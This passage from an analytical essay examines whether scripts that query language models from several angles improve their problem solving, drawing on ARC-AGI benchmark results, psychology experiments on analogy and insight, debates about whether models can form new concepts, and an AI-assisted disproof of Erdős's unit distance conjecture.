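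The calculation also shows what dxu was worried about. Suppose the model finds five of the steps with a chance of 0.1 each and the sixth with a chance of one in a billion. Even with exact checks, the script needs about a billion tries. If describing the problem from a new angle raised the chance of the sixth step to 1%, the total would fall to about 150. But if no angle helps, the script fails, and only a better model can solve the problem.

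The script should add most in fields where people can test unfinished work. Real problems don't come divided into steps, and often nobody can tell that a step was right until the whole solution works. A mathematician can check a lemma, a small result on the way to a larger one, as soon as it has a proof, but a biologist with half a hypothesis usually has nothing to check.

### Comparing scripts at equal cost

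Early estimates of what scripts add were large. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

where C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what training would have needed to match the improved system without the improvement. If a script makes a model as good as one trained with five times the computing power, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed came out above 5 and some above 20. They took their figures from other people's papers, ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate.

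In the same survey, a script in which a model plans, acts and learns from its mistakes had a gain above 10 on a programming test, but used about 80 times as much computing per task. Having a trained checker choose among 100 solutions to a mathematics problem had a gain above 26 and used about 200 times as much. These comparisons show that a script with a lot of extra computing beats one plain answer, but not that the script uses the extra computing better than plain repetition would.

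The difference matters especially for scripts that give several copies of a model different roles and have them debate. Suppose five copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. Two rounds of debate add ten replies to the five first answers, making 15 calls. A majority vote among 15 independent answers would be right 79% of the time, so a debate that reached 75% would beat the five-answer vote but do worse than a vote that used the same number of calls.

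Adding votes makes the result worse on problems that most attempts get wrong. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 32% of the time with five answers and 21% with fifteen. A debate could be worth the computation on such problems if the copies can recognise the better argument, although copies of one model often make the same mistake.

*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, a 2024 blog post, contains a small comparison with equal numbers of calls. It uses ARC-AGI puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The script had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short programs that might carry out the change, ran them on the example pairs, and asked for improved versions of the best ones. With up to 500 programs per puzzle, the script set a public record of 53.6%. The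 previous record, also from a script, was 43%, and the best models alone scored 18%.

Two versions of the script had 200 calls each for 60 training puzzles. The first wrote 200 programs independently and solved 42 puzzles. The second wrote 50 at a time, using the best ones to guide the next batch, and solved 45. Its first 50 programs, written before any revision, solved 26 puzzles, and the later batches added 19. The first version presumably solved about as many with its first 50 programs, so its other 150 added about 16. Revision therefore seems to have added very little beyond what more tries would have given, and a difference of three puzzles could easily be chance.

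That is far from the saving in the six-step example, even though a program checked every attempt. The script can use the examples to measure how close a program comes, but a program that gets most cells right may still follow the wrong rule, so the script can't treat it as a completed step. Revision helped most with programs that were wrong in only a cell or two. The author also found that the choice of worked example in the prompt mattered, but rewording the reasoning instructions made no meaningful difference.

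### Showing one puzzle in three ways

The best-documented search with several representations uses ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of these puzzles that allows two guesses for each grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a script that presents each puzzle as text, as a picture and as a programming task. It collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In each of three separate calls, GPT-5.2 then reads all the candidates with their reasoning and picks the two most convincing.

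The representations were more than rewordings. In early experiments, slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones. Land suggests this may be because the models read an exact picture cell by cell, as if it were a table of numbers, while a distorted one made them look at shapes and symmetries.

When ARC Prize announced the script's result on 3 February 2026, it led the leaderboard:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
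|---|---|---|
| Land's script, with three models | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's script, with Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview version | 45.1% | $77.16 |

Land compares his result with the best standalone models and counts the 54.0% entry among them, but his own table lists that entry as a refinement system built by the company Poetiq. The fairest baseline is probably GPT-5.2, which scored 20 points less at about a twentieth of the cost. Failed calls to the companies' servers added to the script's cost, which Land says is usually nearer $20. Nobody reported what GPT-5.2 would score if a script spent the same money simply running it repeatedly. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only one point more, so extra spending alone didn't guarantee a much higher score.

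Land analysed a separate run on 120 public puzzles with 167 test grids in total. The script solved 128 grids. A simple vote among the same candidates would have solved 120, so most of the script's success came from collecting many candidates. The judges added seven grids. In one, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and a single candidate was right. They added another grid by combining parts of several wrong answers into a correct one that no candidate had given.

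They also missed 17 grids for which at least one candidate was right. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judge rejected the few that accounted for them.

The script produced all 29 candidates for 130 of the grids. The correct candidates came only from text for two of these grids, only from pictures for six, and only from code for seven. At most 15 of the grids therefore depended on one particular representation. The true number is probably smaller, because a grid with just one correct candidate counts toward the 15 even if the representation made no difference.

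For one puzzle, chance is a poor explanation of the code candidates' advantage. Seven of the 11 code candidates solved its first grid, and none of the 18 others did. If seven correct answers were distributed at random among the 29 candidates, all seven would be code candidates about once in 4,700 times. The puzzle requires following the edge of a shape, which is easy to write as a program.

Even this doesn't prove that a new representation brought out different knowledge. The code candidates could test their programs on the example pairs and correct them, an exact partial check that the others lacked. The groups also used different mixtures of models. Land ran no version with one part removed, because a full run cost about $2,400. The data shows at most that a varied set of candidates solved more than any one group in it. The representation, the checks and the models may all have contributed.

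Land reports that two other forms of guidance, fixed reasoning templates and repeated refinement of earlier answers, reduced the variety of candidates and lowered performance. A script can narrow the range of ideas a strong model produces by prescribing how it reasons or by showing it a wrong answer too early.

### What training adds

Nine days later, a new version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think broke the record, scoring 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, almost 12 points more than Land's script. Land had warned that scores for single models could nearly double from one release to the next, and that a fixed script's lead would shrink as its models improved. The comparison isn't purely between a script and a model, though, because Deep Think may have carried out a search of its own. Its preview version cost twice as much per puzzle as the script, so it evidently did a great deal of computing before each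 answer.

Much of the recent progress in models comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as answers that pass an exact checker. This training may give models new abilities, or it may make existing abilities easier to draw out. If it does the latter, a script with enough calls could get the same results from the model from before the training.

The natural test is to give both models many tries. If the original catches up, training only made its solutions more common. The result depends on the number of tries, as the six-step example shows. Suppose training raises the chance of finding each step from 0.1 to 0.5. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 64 tries instead of once in a million. With a thousand tries, the trained model almost certainly succeeds and the original has a 0.1% chance, so training appears to have added a new ability. With ten million,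 both almost certainly succeed, and the same training appears only to have made an existing ability easier to reach.

The example also shows how training can improve a skill the model almost never displays. A batch of attempts at the six-step problem would contain no success to reward. But the model already solves one-step problems 10% of the time and two-step problems 1% of the time. If what it learns from these carries over, it can later solve problems that it could not learn from at first.

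Training can also make a model less useful to a script. Suppose the original model uses a rare but correct method in 2% of its answers. It then has a 98% chance of using the method at least once in 200 tries. If training eliminates the method by chance, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis allows, the trained model may do better on a single try, but no number of tries will produce the method. A script that makes thousands of calls might therefore do better with the original model.

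Developers can also train a model on what a script finds. The 2024 blog post on ARC puzzles proposes running its script thousands of times and training the model further on every correct solution. If that works, the model can produce in one call solutions that used to take hundreds of calls.

Training now clearly provides some gains that once needed a script or a special prompt. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, prompting a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as increasing its training compute more than nine times. Reasoning models now reason this way in mathematics and coding without being prompted to. Newer models also have much less need for the tree search that helped GPT-4 in Game of 24. MIRAGE's small gains on school problems fit the same pattern.

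### One model on two harnesses

Scripts still matter for strong models. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the fixed grids with interactive environments that a system has to explore. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, on the same day.

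The second harness used OpenAI's features for managing the context. A long series of moves fills the context with old observations, and if the script drops the wrong ones, the model may have to rediscover a rule it had already found. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, because the second harness was tailored to OpenAI's system.

dxu could accept this result. Astra could evidently do what the environments required, and the Standard harness kept it from doing so consistently. But the gap of 37 points is also much larger than the 20 points between Land's script and GPT-5.2, and nothing in ARC Prize's description of the two harnesses involves asking from more angles. On long tasks, the storage line of the loop may matter more than the line that chooses the next question.

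## How people solve new problems, and how models compare

The proposal assumes that a model can contain the parts of a solution but fail to use them until it is asked the right question. People have the same difficulty, and psychologists have measured it with a problem that Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

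### Analogies that people don't notice

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had students read a story before trying Duncker's problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads leading to it from all sides are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. When students knew that the story might help, 76% proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of students who read no story. With a looser analogy, in which the general divides his troops to put on an impressive parade, the figure was 49%.

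Another experiment tested whether students would use the story without being told to. Students memorised the general's story and two unrelated ones for what looked like a memory test, then worked on the tumour problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 students that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them solved the problem. Only three of the 15 students who weren't told this solved it. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the analogy. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well.

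These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. In the early studies, as summarised by Pedone and colleagues (2001), about 10% of people found the solution without a story, about 30% found it after reading one, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint to use the story. In a later replication (*Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*), Bauernschmidt found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never read it.

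The hint works like the angle supplied in the first line of the loop. It gets people to search knowledge they already have, without explaining the analogy or naming the story. However, the experimenters knew that one of three stories contained the solution. When a script picks from a million stored ideas, there is no guarantee that any of them will help.

People are also worst at noticing the analogies that such a script is meant to find. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) reported that spontaneous transfer is much rarer when two problems come from different fields and look dissimilar. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) concludes that unprompted analogy is too high a bar for intelligence, since much human thinking would fail it. That is fair for individuals, but a discovery needs only one person to notice the analogy. If each of a hundred independent researchers has a one in 15 chance of noticing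 it, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will. A hundred calls to one model are less independent than that many people with different educations.

Models have shown a similar weakness. According to *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), GPT-3 found the converging-rays solution after reading the general's story, but when the researchers added unrelated stories, it went back to its first idea of injecting a radioactive source into the tumour. Repeating this test with a current model would show little, because the problem and its solution have been in print for decades.

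A good analogy also leads people to suggest fewer other ideas. Without a story, 28% of the students suggested protecting the healthy tissue, for example with a shield, but only 2% did after reading about the general's attack. The average number of other ideas fell from 2.1 to 1.2. Land saw a similar effect in his script, where earlier answers reduced the variety of candidates. People can't forget a story on demand, but a script can avoid this effect by trying each angle in a separate call.

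Gick and Holyoak also tested whether people build on their own ideas. They asked 45 students how the general might take the fortress, and 22 thought of dividing the army. Of those 22, 41% went on to propose converging rays, compared with 76% of students who had read the finished story. The 22 had proposed roughly three military plans each, so the useful one was mixed in with others. A good idea could get lost among a script's notes in the same way. Students also transferred bad ideas. Those who sent small groups down a single road, one after another, often suggested spreading the rays over time, which would affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

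### Getting past an impasse

Sometimes a solver has to drop an assumption. In matchstick arithmetic, the player corrects a false equation by moving one stick. Given III = III + III, most people try to change the numbers, but no such move works. The solution is to turn the upright stick of the plus sign, which gives III = III = III. Psychologists call this kind of change restructuring. It often follows an impasse, when the solver has run out of ideas, and the answer may then seem to come all at once.

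In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) had 189 people think aloud while solving five of these puzzles. One group could use the same kind of trick on every puzzle, while the other needed a different kind each time. The first group improved faster, and its members were more likely to say, without being asked, what kind of problem they were working on. Nasvytis and Fan suggest that people can put a transferable insight into words, even if they can't describe what led up to it.

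A script can easily keep a sentence such as "check whether the sign can change" in its notes, which is encouraging. What leads up to the insight is harder to supply, because people can't describe it and so rarely write it down for models to learn from.

A script can encourage restructuring by presenting a problem in another form, as Land's did with text, pictures and code. But people restructure when they notice they are stuck, and a script needs some signal that its current approach has failed. A model's confidence can be a poor signal, as GPT-4o's was in MIRAGE's Game of 24 test.

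### Finding what distant ideas share

The Remote Associates Test, which the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick introduced in 1962, gives three words and asks for a fourth that links them. For "sandwich", "golf" and "house", the answer is "club". Each word alone has stronger associations, such as bread or a ball, so the solver has to reach a weaker one that all three share. A script could do this by asking the model for a long list of associations for each word in separate calls and comparing the lists. Real problems are harder because nobody has picked out three clues that point to the answer.

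*CREATE* (Yang, Jangra and Muresan, 2026) replaced the words with photographs. One puzzle shows a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver, all names of cocktails. In results from October 2026, 25 people each tried 16 of 80 puzzles, with five people attempting each puzzle. They solved 22.8% on average, with up to three guesses per puzzle. When the prompt simply asked for the shared concept, only Claude Opus 5.5, of the 11 models tested, did better than people.

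| | Photographs, plain question | Photographs, task explained | Photographs, name the words first | Words as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 73.8% |

The explained version included an instruction to look for another meaning of each word. Like the hint in the radiation experiment, this instruction indicated where to search without giving the answer. It clearly helped these two strong models, but five of the other nine did worse with it, so an angle that helps one model can hurt another.

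The last column suggests that the models could make most of the associations once they had the words. People didn't try that version, so the result can't show that models associate better than people. That version may also suit language models unusually well, because Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed the words.

Models did not always find the link even with the right words in context. In the 146 runs where a model correctly named all three words from the photographs, it found the link 26% of the time, compared with 53% when the researchers supplied the same words as text. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pictures interfered. About 23% of the models' wrong answers described what the photographs literally showed, compared with 9% of people's. Shown a Danish flag, a French horn and a bear claw, one model answered "Denmark" instead of "pastry". This limits what a scaffold gains by collecting the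 right facts, because distracting material beside them can still mislead the model.

People gave up on 37.5% of the puzzles, while the models always gave an answer. Giving up can be useful because a solver or a script can treat it as a signal to try something else.

Between them, the five people solved 70% of the puzzles. If each person had an independent 22.8% chance of solving each puzzle, the figure would be 1 − (1 − 0.228)⁵, or about 73%. The five people's attempts were therefore almost as varied as five independent tries. Claude Opus 5.5 solved four puzzles that none of the people solved, but missed 34 that at least one of them did.

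### Taking a break and searching memory

Many people report that a solution came to them after they had stopped working on a problem, which psychologists call incubation. Gick and Holyoak tested it with ten students who worked on the tumour problem, memorised an unrelated story and then tried again. One had solved the problem before the break, and none of the other nine solved it afterwards. This is weak evidence against incubation, partly because memorising a story isn't much of a rest and partly because so few students took part. If the break had given each of the nine a 20% chance of solving the problem, all of them would still have failed about 13% of the time.

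Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve an insight problem did better after they happened to meet a relevant clue in a later task, although nobody had told them it was relevant. This supports the explanation that a pause helps partly because people come across a hint while they still have the problem in mind.

A script can copy this by keeping a list of unsolved problems and checking it whenever new information arrives. The pause itself doesn't help a model with fixed weights, because the same context produces the same answer probabilities a week later. But one common explanation of incubation is that people gradually forget a misleading first approach, and a script can do that immediately by starting a new call.

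Searching memory for ideas can also take a person far from the starting point. People asked to name animals often list several pets, run out, and move on to farm animals. Psychologists compare this to an animal leaving a patch when food becomes scarce. The loop does something similar whenever it switches angles.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, traced how the topic moved in 308 discussions between people and 3,574 between copies of language models. They represented the meaning of each contribution as a point, given by a list of numbers, and the discussion as a path through these points. Both kinds of team had more creative ideas when the discussion ranged widely. Human teams did best with small steps and frequent changes of direction, while model teams did best when they covered a wide area by a short route and didn't need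 to connect one step to the next.

This fits a script that jumps straight to a new field, but the results are correlations. The features of the path alone explained only 8.6% of the variation in creativity for the models' ideas and 11.6% for people's. A conversation is also only indirect evidence of how any one person searches memory.

### Learning by thinking

Each of these processes can teach the solver something new without a new observation of the problem. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls this "learning by thinking" and describes four ways it happens.

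One way people solve new problems is by explaining things to themselves. For example, people overestimate how well they understand a zip until they try to explain it. Another way is to simulate the problem mentally. If three gears sit in a row and the left one turns clockwise, most people work out which way the right one turns by picturing them. People also learn by comparing cases, as Darwin did with animal breeding and natural selection, and by plain reasoning.

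Reasoning can lead to conclusions surprisingly far from its premises. Lombrozo's example starts from "everyone loves anyone who loves someone" and "Sarah loves Taylor Swift". Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah. That means everyone loves someone, so everyone loves everyone. Therefore, Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris. The two premises together imply this conclusion, but few people would see it at once.

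Lombrozo's answer to the puzzle is that thinking makes knowledge accessible. The person already had the basis for the conclusion but could not use it until they had put it in a suitable form. Minds with limited resources can't work out every consequence of a fact when they learn it, so they construct what they need when a problem requires it. The argument for questioning a model from several angles is very similar.

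She finds parallels in language models. In her example, a user asks GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700. GPT-4 first answers no, then does the multiplication and corrects itself. In "analogical prompting", a model writes three to five varied examples with solutions before it tries to solve a new problem. Researchers found that this improved results in mathematics and coding, although some gains were small. The method combines lines 1 to 3 of the loop in a single prompt.

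The judging step also has a human parallel. In one study, people assessed arguments without knowing that they had written some of them earlier, and they rejected their own invalid arguments about two thirds of the time. A script can likewise have the model judge an argument in a new call that doesn't show where the argument came from.

Lombrozo doesn't claim that people and models use the same mechanisms. The experiments on people rarely isolate learning by thinking, because researchers usually supply the analogy or the examples.

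### Unusual ideas and working solutions

Comparisons of people and models on creative tasks can seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. In some, raters score how original and useful an idea sounds, while others test whether an answer is correct or a plan works.

In results from May 2026, Hu and colleagues compared 4,541 ideas from teams of language models with 341 ideas from 114 human teams. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste and coping with an imaginary "sorry pandemic". Five people rated the ideas without knowing who or what had produced them, and each idea's creativity score was its novelty multiplied by its usefulness. The models' ideas averaged 0.297 and the human teams' ideas averaged 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of the gap came from novelty, since the usefulness scores were almost the same.

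The best model idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but the models had 13 times as many chances to produce an outstanding one. It is fairer to compare the score that the top 5% of each group exceeded, 0.47 for models and 0.31 for people. But nobody tried the ideas out. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas for experiments, the models' early lead in the ratings disappeared.

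A single copy of o3, thinking at length, had most of the advantage over people that o3 showed in teams. It scored 0.306, while the best team arrangement scored 0.345, and it accounted for about 80% of the gap between that team and the humans. The way the team discussed ideas made a large difference to GPT-4.1, which doesn't think at length before answering, but very little to o3 at its highest setting.

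The result on roles is more discouraging for the proposal. Hu and colleagues gave the members of some GPT-4.1 teams different personas, a common way to create angles. Creativity barely changed, at 0.267 with different personas and 0.269 without any. Novelty fell from 0.541 to 0.480, while usefulness rose. The test used one older model, but it shows that different roles can make ideas more conventional.

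Looking for an original answer can also lead to a wrong one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) paired real riddles with nearly identical questions that have a plain answer. In a familiar riddle, a man who lives on the tenth floor takes the lift to the seventh and walks up the rest because he can't reach the higher buttons. If the text adds that the lift goes no higher than the seventh floor, that explains why he walks. People tended to take the real riddles too literally, while models tended to invent clever answers to the plain questions. A script that always asks for an unusual approach could make models do this more often.

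Most models did worse than people on CREATE, where each puzzle has one correct answer. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2025), an older test, required a series of working solutions. It put models into 36 text versions of escape-room games, where a player might have to pry open a lid with a wooden stick. A model got a hint after 50 actions without progress. People needed 4.3 hints per game on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed 9.0, and GPT-4o needed 10.3.

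Qian and colleagues then added a scaffold, a script that kept a list of unsolved tasks and the actions that had failed on each. Whenever the model found a new object or task, the script prompted it to consider how the available objects might help. With the scaffold, GPT-4o needed 5.0 hints and 453 actions per game, down from 724 actions without it. People took 258 actions, and the shortest possible solution averaged 108. This is a large improvement on a task that requires working solutions. However, the action counts leave out the extra model calls for planning and reflection, so the two setups weren't compared at a matched budget.

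These results are for 2024 models, and nobody appears to have published EscapeBench scores for 2026 models. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out which software functions to use in unfamiliar settings, so its scores would not be directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires exploring an unfamiliar environment, suggest that the old gap is a poor guide to what current models can do.

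### Whether recombination can reach a new concept

All these tests use concepts that people already have. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a powerful mind must also be able to form its own. He calls an idea "originary" for someone who arrives at it independently, even if others had it before. A child who works out what a chair is has an originary idea, though not a new one. Because models get most of their concepts from text, using a concept skilfully doesn't show that they could have formed it themselves. If models can't form their own concepts, a script could recombine their knowledge indefinitely without reaching a concept that the text lacks.

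The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction. She counts an idea as creative if the person could not have had it before, even if someone else already had. *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (Nair, Gizzi and Sinapov, 2024) applies her three forms of creativity to AI: exploring an existing way of thinking, combining familiar ideas, and changing the way of thinking itself. These roughly match new instances, new combinations and new concepts.

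How hard it is to form a new concept depends on what counts as one. Nair and colleagues describe a robot that has to move beans but has no spoon. If it discovers that a glass can scoop them, it has enlarged its set of concepts. By that standard, the objection fails, because a model that pries open a lid with a stick has also enlarged its set of concepts.

In the comments on his post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT, 2023) asked for much more than a useful new definition. He argued that a short program could print definitions of topological spaces (abstract versions of geometric shapes) in which every subset with one property also has a second. Pairing up 100 properties this way would give 9,900 definitions, and he expected some to be new and useful. He would have been impressed if a model had been the first to arrive at one of the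 standard notions of curvature. He also wanted to see understanding in how a model uses an idea, for example when it finds new cases or reshapes the idea to fit new facts.

One reply is that models already infer regularities that no text states, as in *Connecting the Dots*, although the concepts there were familiar. Nick Tarleton, another commenter, thought reasoning models could go further. Suppose a model had never read about angular momentum, a measure of how much rotation an object has, and was given several problems where it matters. Tarleton expected the model to notice that the quantity r × p, which combines an object's position r with its momentum p, kept appearing. He said he had no experiment to support this, but Benson-Tilsen replied that he would not be very surprised if it happened.

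The exchange led Benson-Tilsen to concede that most concepts are "smeared out" over intellectual history. He had used angular momentum as an example of something truly new, but when he looked into its past, he found that people had worked on it in detail long before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, the operation in r × p. There may be no single moment when a concept appears, which makes it hard to say what a model would have to invent.

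Raemon, a third commenter, went further. He thought creativity was mostly combining concepts, and that very able people have better building blocks and search among them more efficiently. He thought models mainly lacked the habit of noticing when their work was superficial and the persistence to follow a plan for a long time. A scaffold could try to supply both. Benson-Tilsen answered that differences between adults reveal little about intelligence, because nearly every child already does the hard part by building a picture of the world.

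A concept's gradual history helps the script only if the intermediate ideas were useful on their own. In the six-step example, a search succeeded because a checker could confirm each step. Some concepts also developed through steps that people could check. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Physicists now see this as a case of the conservation of angular momentum, but astronomers could test and use it without that idea. If the early forms of a concept become useful only once the whole theory exists, the loop has no basis for keeping them and may discard them.

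Supporters of recombination would therefore have to show a model forming a concept that its training text lacks, recognising the concept's value without human help, and using it to solve problems the concept wasn't designed for. One example would refute the claim that models can't do this at all. Before calling models equal to people, Benson-Tilsen wants them to produce many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting as their own.

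His side has to say in advance what would count, or it can dismiss any success as recombination. It also has to show that models fail even with enough time and a good script, on concepts that people do form under similar conditions. Ben Pace, another commenter, predicted that within three years no language model would produce a new concept that was widely adopted in any field, for instance by a tenth of the people working in it. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, apart from marginal cases in which a model helped somewhat. Those three years ended around the middle of 2026. Schneier describes two groups of AI results in mathematics from that year, counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and neither includes an obvious example of such a concept. But widespread adoption takes time, so a concept from 2026 could hardly have met the test yet.

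### Data, memory, experiments and the choice of problem

People learn from far less text than models do. One result that would change Benson-Tilsen's mind is a model that matches current ones after training on 300 times less data. He adds that training a small model on the internal activity of a large one wouldn't count, since the large one had already used the data. Demski thinks the gap may be temporary. He points to the BabyLM Challenge, where researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. With changes to the network and repeated passes through the text, these models reached about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. This shows that models can learn from less data than they usually do, but GPT-2 was far from able to do research. The gap matters most for new problems, because there is little text about a subject that nobody has studied.

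Memory across days is a separate problem. In the draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner agrees with Herd that a bare language model lacks lasting memories, and suggests treating it as the inner speech of a larger system. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky observed that children talk themselves through difficult tasks. For example, many children learn to tie their shoes with a rhyme about rabbit ears, which keeps the steps in order and their attention on the goal. A scaffold's notes can do something similar for a model, but a model with fixed weights needs the notes every time, unlike a child, who eventually no longer needs the rhyme.

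A child also learns about chairs by climbing on them and knocking them over. Thinking can reveal that two beliefs conflict, but it often can't show which one is true. An experiment often can, and its result is information the model did not have stored.

In all the comparisons above, the researchers chose the problem. Students knew there was a tumour to destroy, and the models knew that three pictures had something in common. A scientist first has to decide which of many open questions is both important and within reach. These tests don't measure that choice. The loop doesn't include it either, because line 1 starts with a given problem.

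## What these systems have solved so far

People chose almost all of the open problems that AI systems have solved, and many came from one list. According to Quanta Magazine, the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Paul Erdős's questions in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones were still open. A company can run a model on every problem in such a list and announce only the successes. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 650 problems will solve six or seven on average. To judge a result, a reader needs to know how the system found it and how often similar attempts failed.

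### A conjecture about distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie in a plane. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, because each point is one unit from its neighbours above and to the right. A finer grid can give more. Since 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, most points of a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8n pairs. Erdős's best grids give n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent falls towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

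On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then refined the argument to show that δ can be 0.014. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter proof that they had checked, with comments from each of the nine mathematicians.

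The points of a grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with larger systems called number fields, in which a number can have f complex coordinates instead of one. In a suitable field, many numbers have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a point moves the point by a distance of 1 in each coordinate, so all the unit distances remain when the points are drawn in the plane using only one coordinate. As f grows, the number of points, n, grows roughly like A^f, and the number of points at distance 1 from each point grows roughly like B^f, where A and B are fixed and above 1. That gives about (AB)^f pairs at distance 1, or n^(1 + log B / log A), so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

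OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems. It described the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The model tried several angles within its own chain of thought. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, read it as moving quickly through ideas from a wide range of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample, and becoming methodical once it reached the crucial idea. A model this strong may not need a script for the first steps of the loop.

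Bloom explains that people had missed the construction because finding it required a mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. If each condition held independently for one expert in ten, only one in 10,000 would have met all four. Sawin adds that the natural first attempt is discouraging, because taking more and more points from any one new field only matches Erdős's bound. Improving on it requires a sequence of ever larger fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in a varying family of fields but kept their size bounded, because growing ones seemed hard to control.

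The result can be described as a new combination, because most of its ingredients were already in the literature. Shankar still considered the idea original and ingenious. Bloom was a little less surprised when he learned that the construction generalised Erdős's, and he noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

Timothy Gowers proposes a measure of how hard such a proof is to find. If an expert could reconstruct the proof from a sequence of hints that takes k bits to write down, then an expert without the hints could try all 2^k sequences. He therefore puts the difficulty at roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hints are known. Here the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try number fields of increasing degree. Going from 10 to 40 bits of hints raises the number of sequences from 1,024 to about a trillion.

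Each such hint is an angle, so the measure also suggests which problems a script could solve by trying one angle after another. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short sequence of hints, and that Guth and Katz's earlier proof of a related conjecture would need a longer one. He calls this speculation, and he doesn't expect progress to stop at problems that need only short sequences.

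### The same problem inside a scaffold

Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, later gave the unit distance problem to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inside a scaffold that covers nearly every step of the loop. It generates strategies in parallel, varying the representation, the main lemma and the proof technique. Other model calls then look for flaws in each strategy. Further calls each receive a random group of strategies with their criticisms and combine the strategies. Each strategy usually enters two or three groups. The script starts on a proof only when one strategy is concrete enough to divide into sections. A shared directory stores useful lemmas, failed approaches and the exact point where each approach failed.

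Without internet access, the system ran 15 rounds of exploration and wrote a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's model. Lin and colleagues don't report an outside check of the draft or a run of Gemini on this problem without the scaffold. They also chose a problem they knew an AI had solved, which isn't possible when working on open problems. Still, the run shows that searching over many strategies can produce this combination of ideas.

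One test compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without the scaffold on 300 theorems from computer science papers published between 2020 and 2026. An automated grader with access to the published proofs accepted 30.3% of the model's direct attempts and 54.0% of its attempts inside the scaffold. The scaffold made far more calls, so the budgets weren't matched. Without the scaffold, Gemini 3.1 DeepThink reached 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Pro reached 68.0%, so GPT-5.6 Pro alone did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the scaffold.

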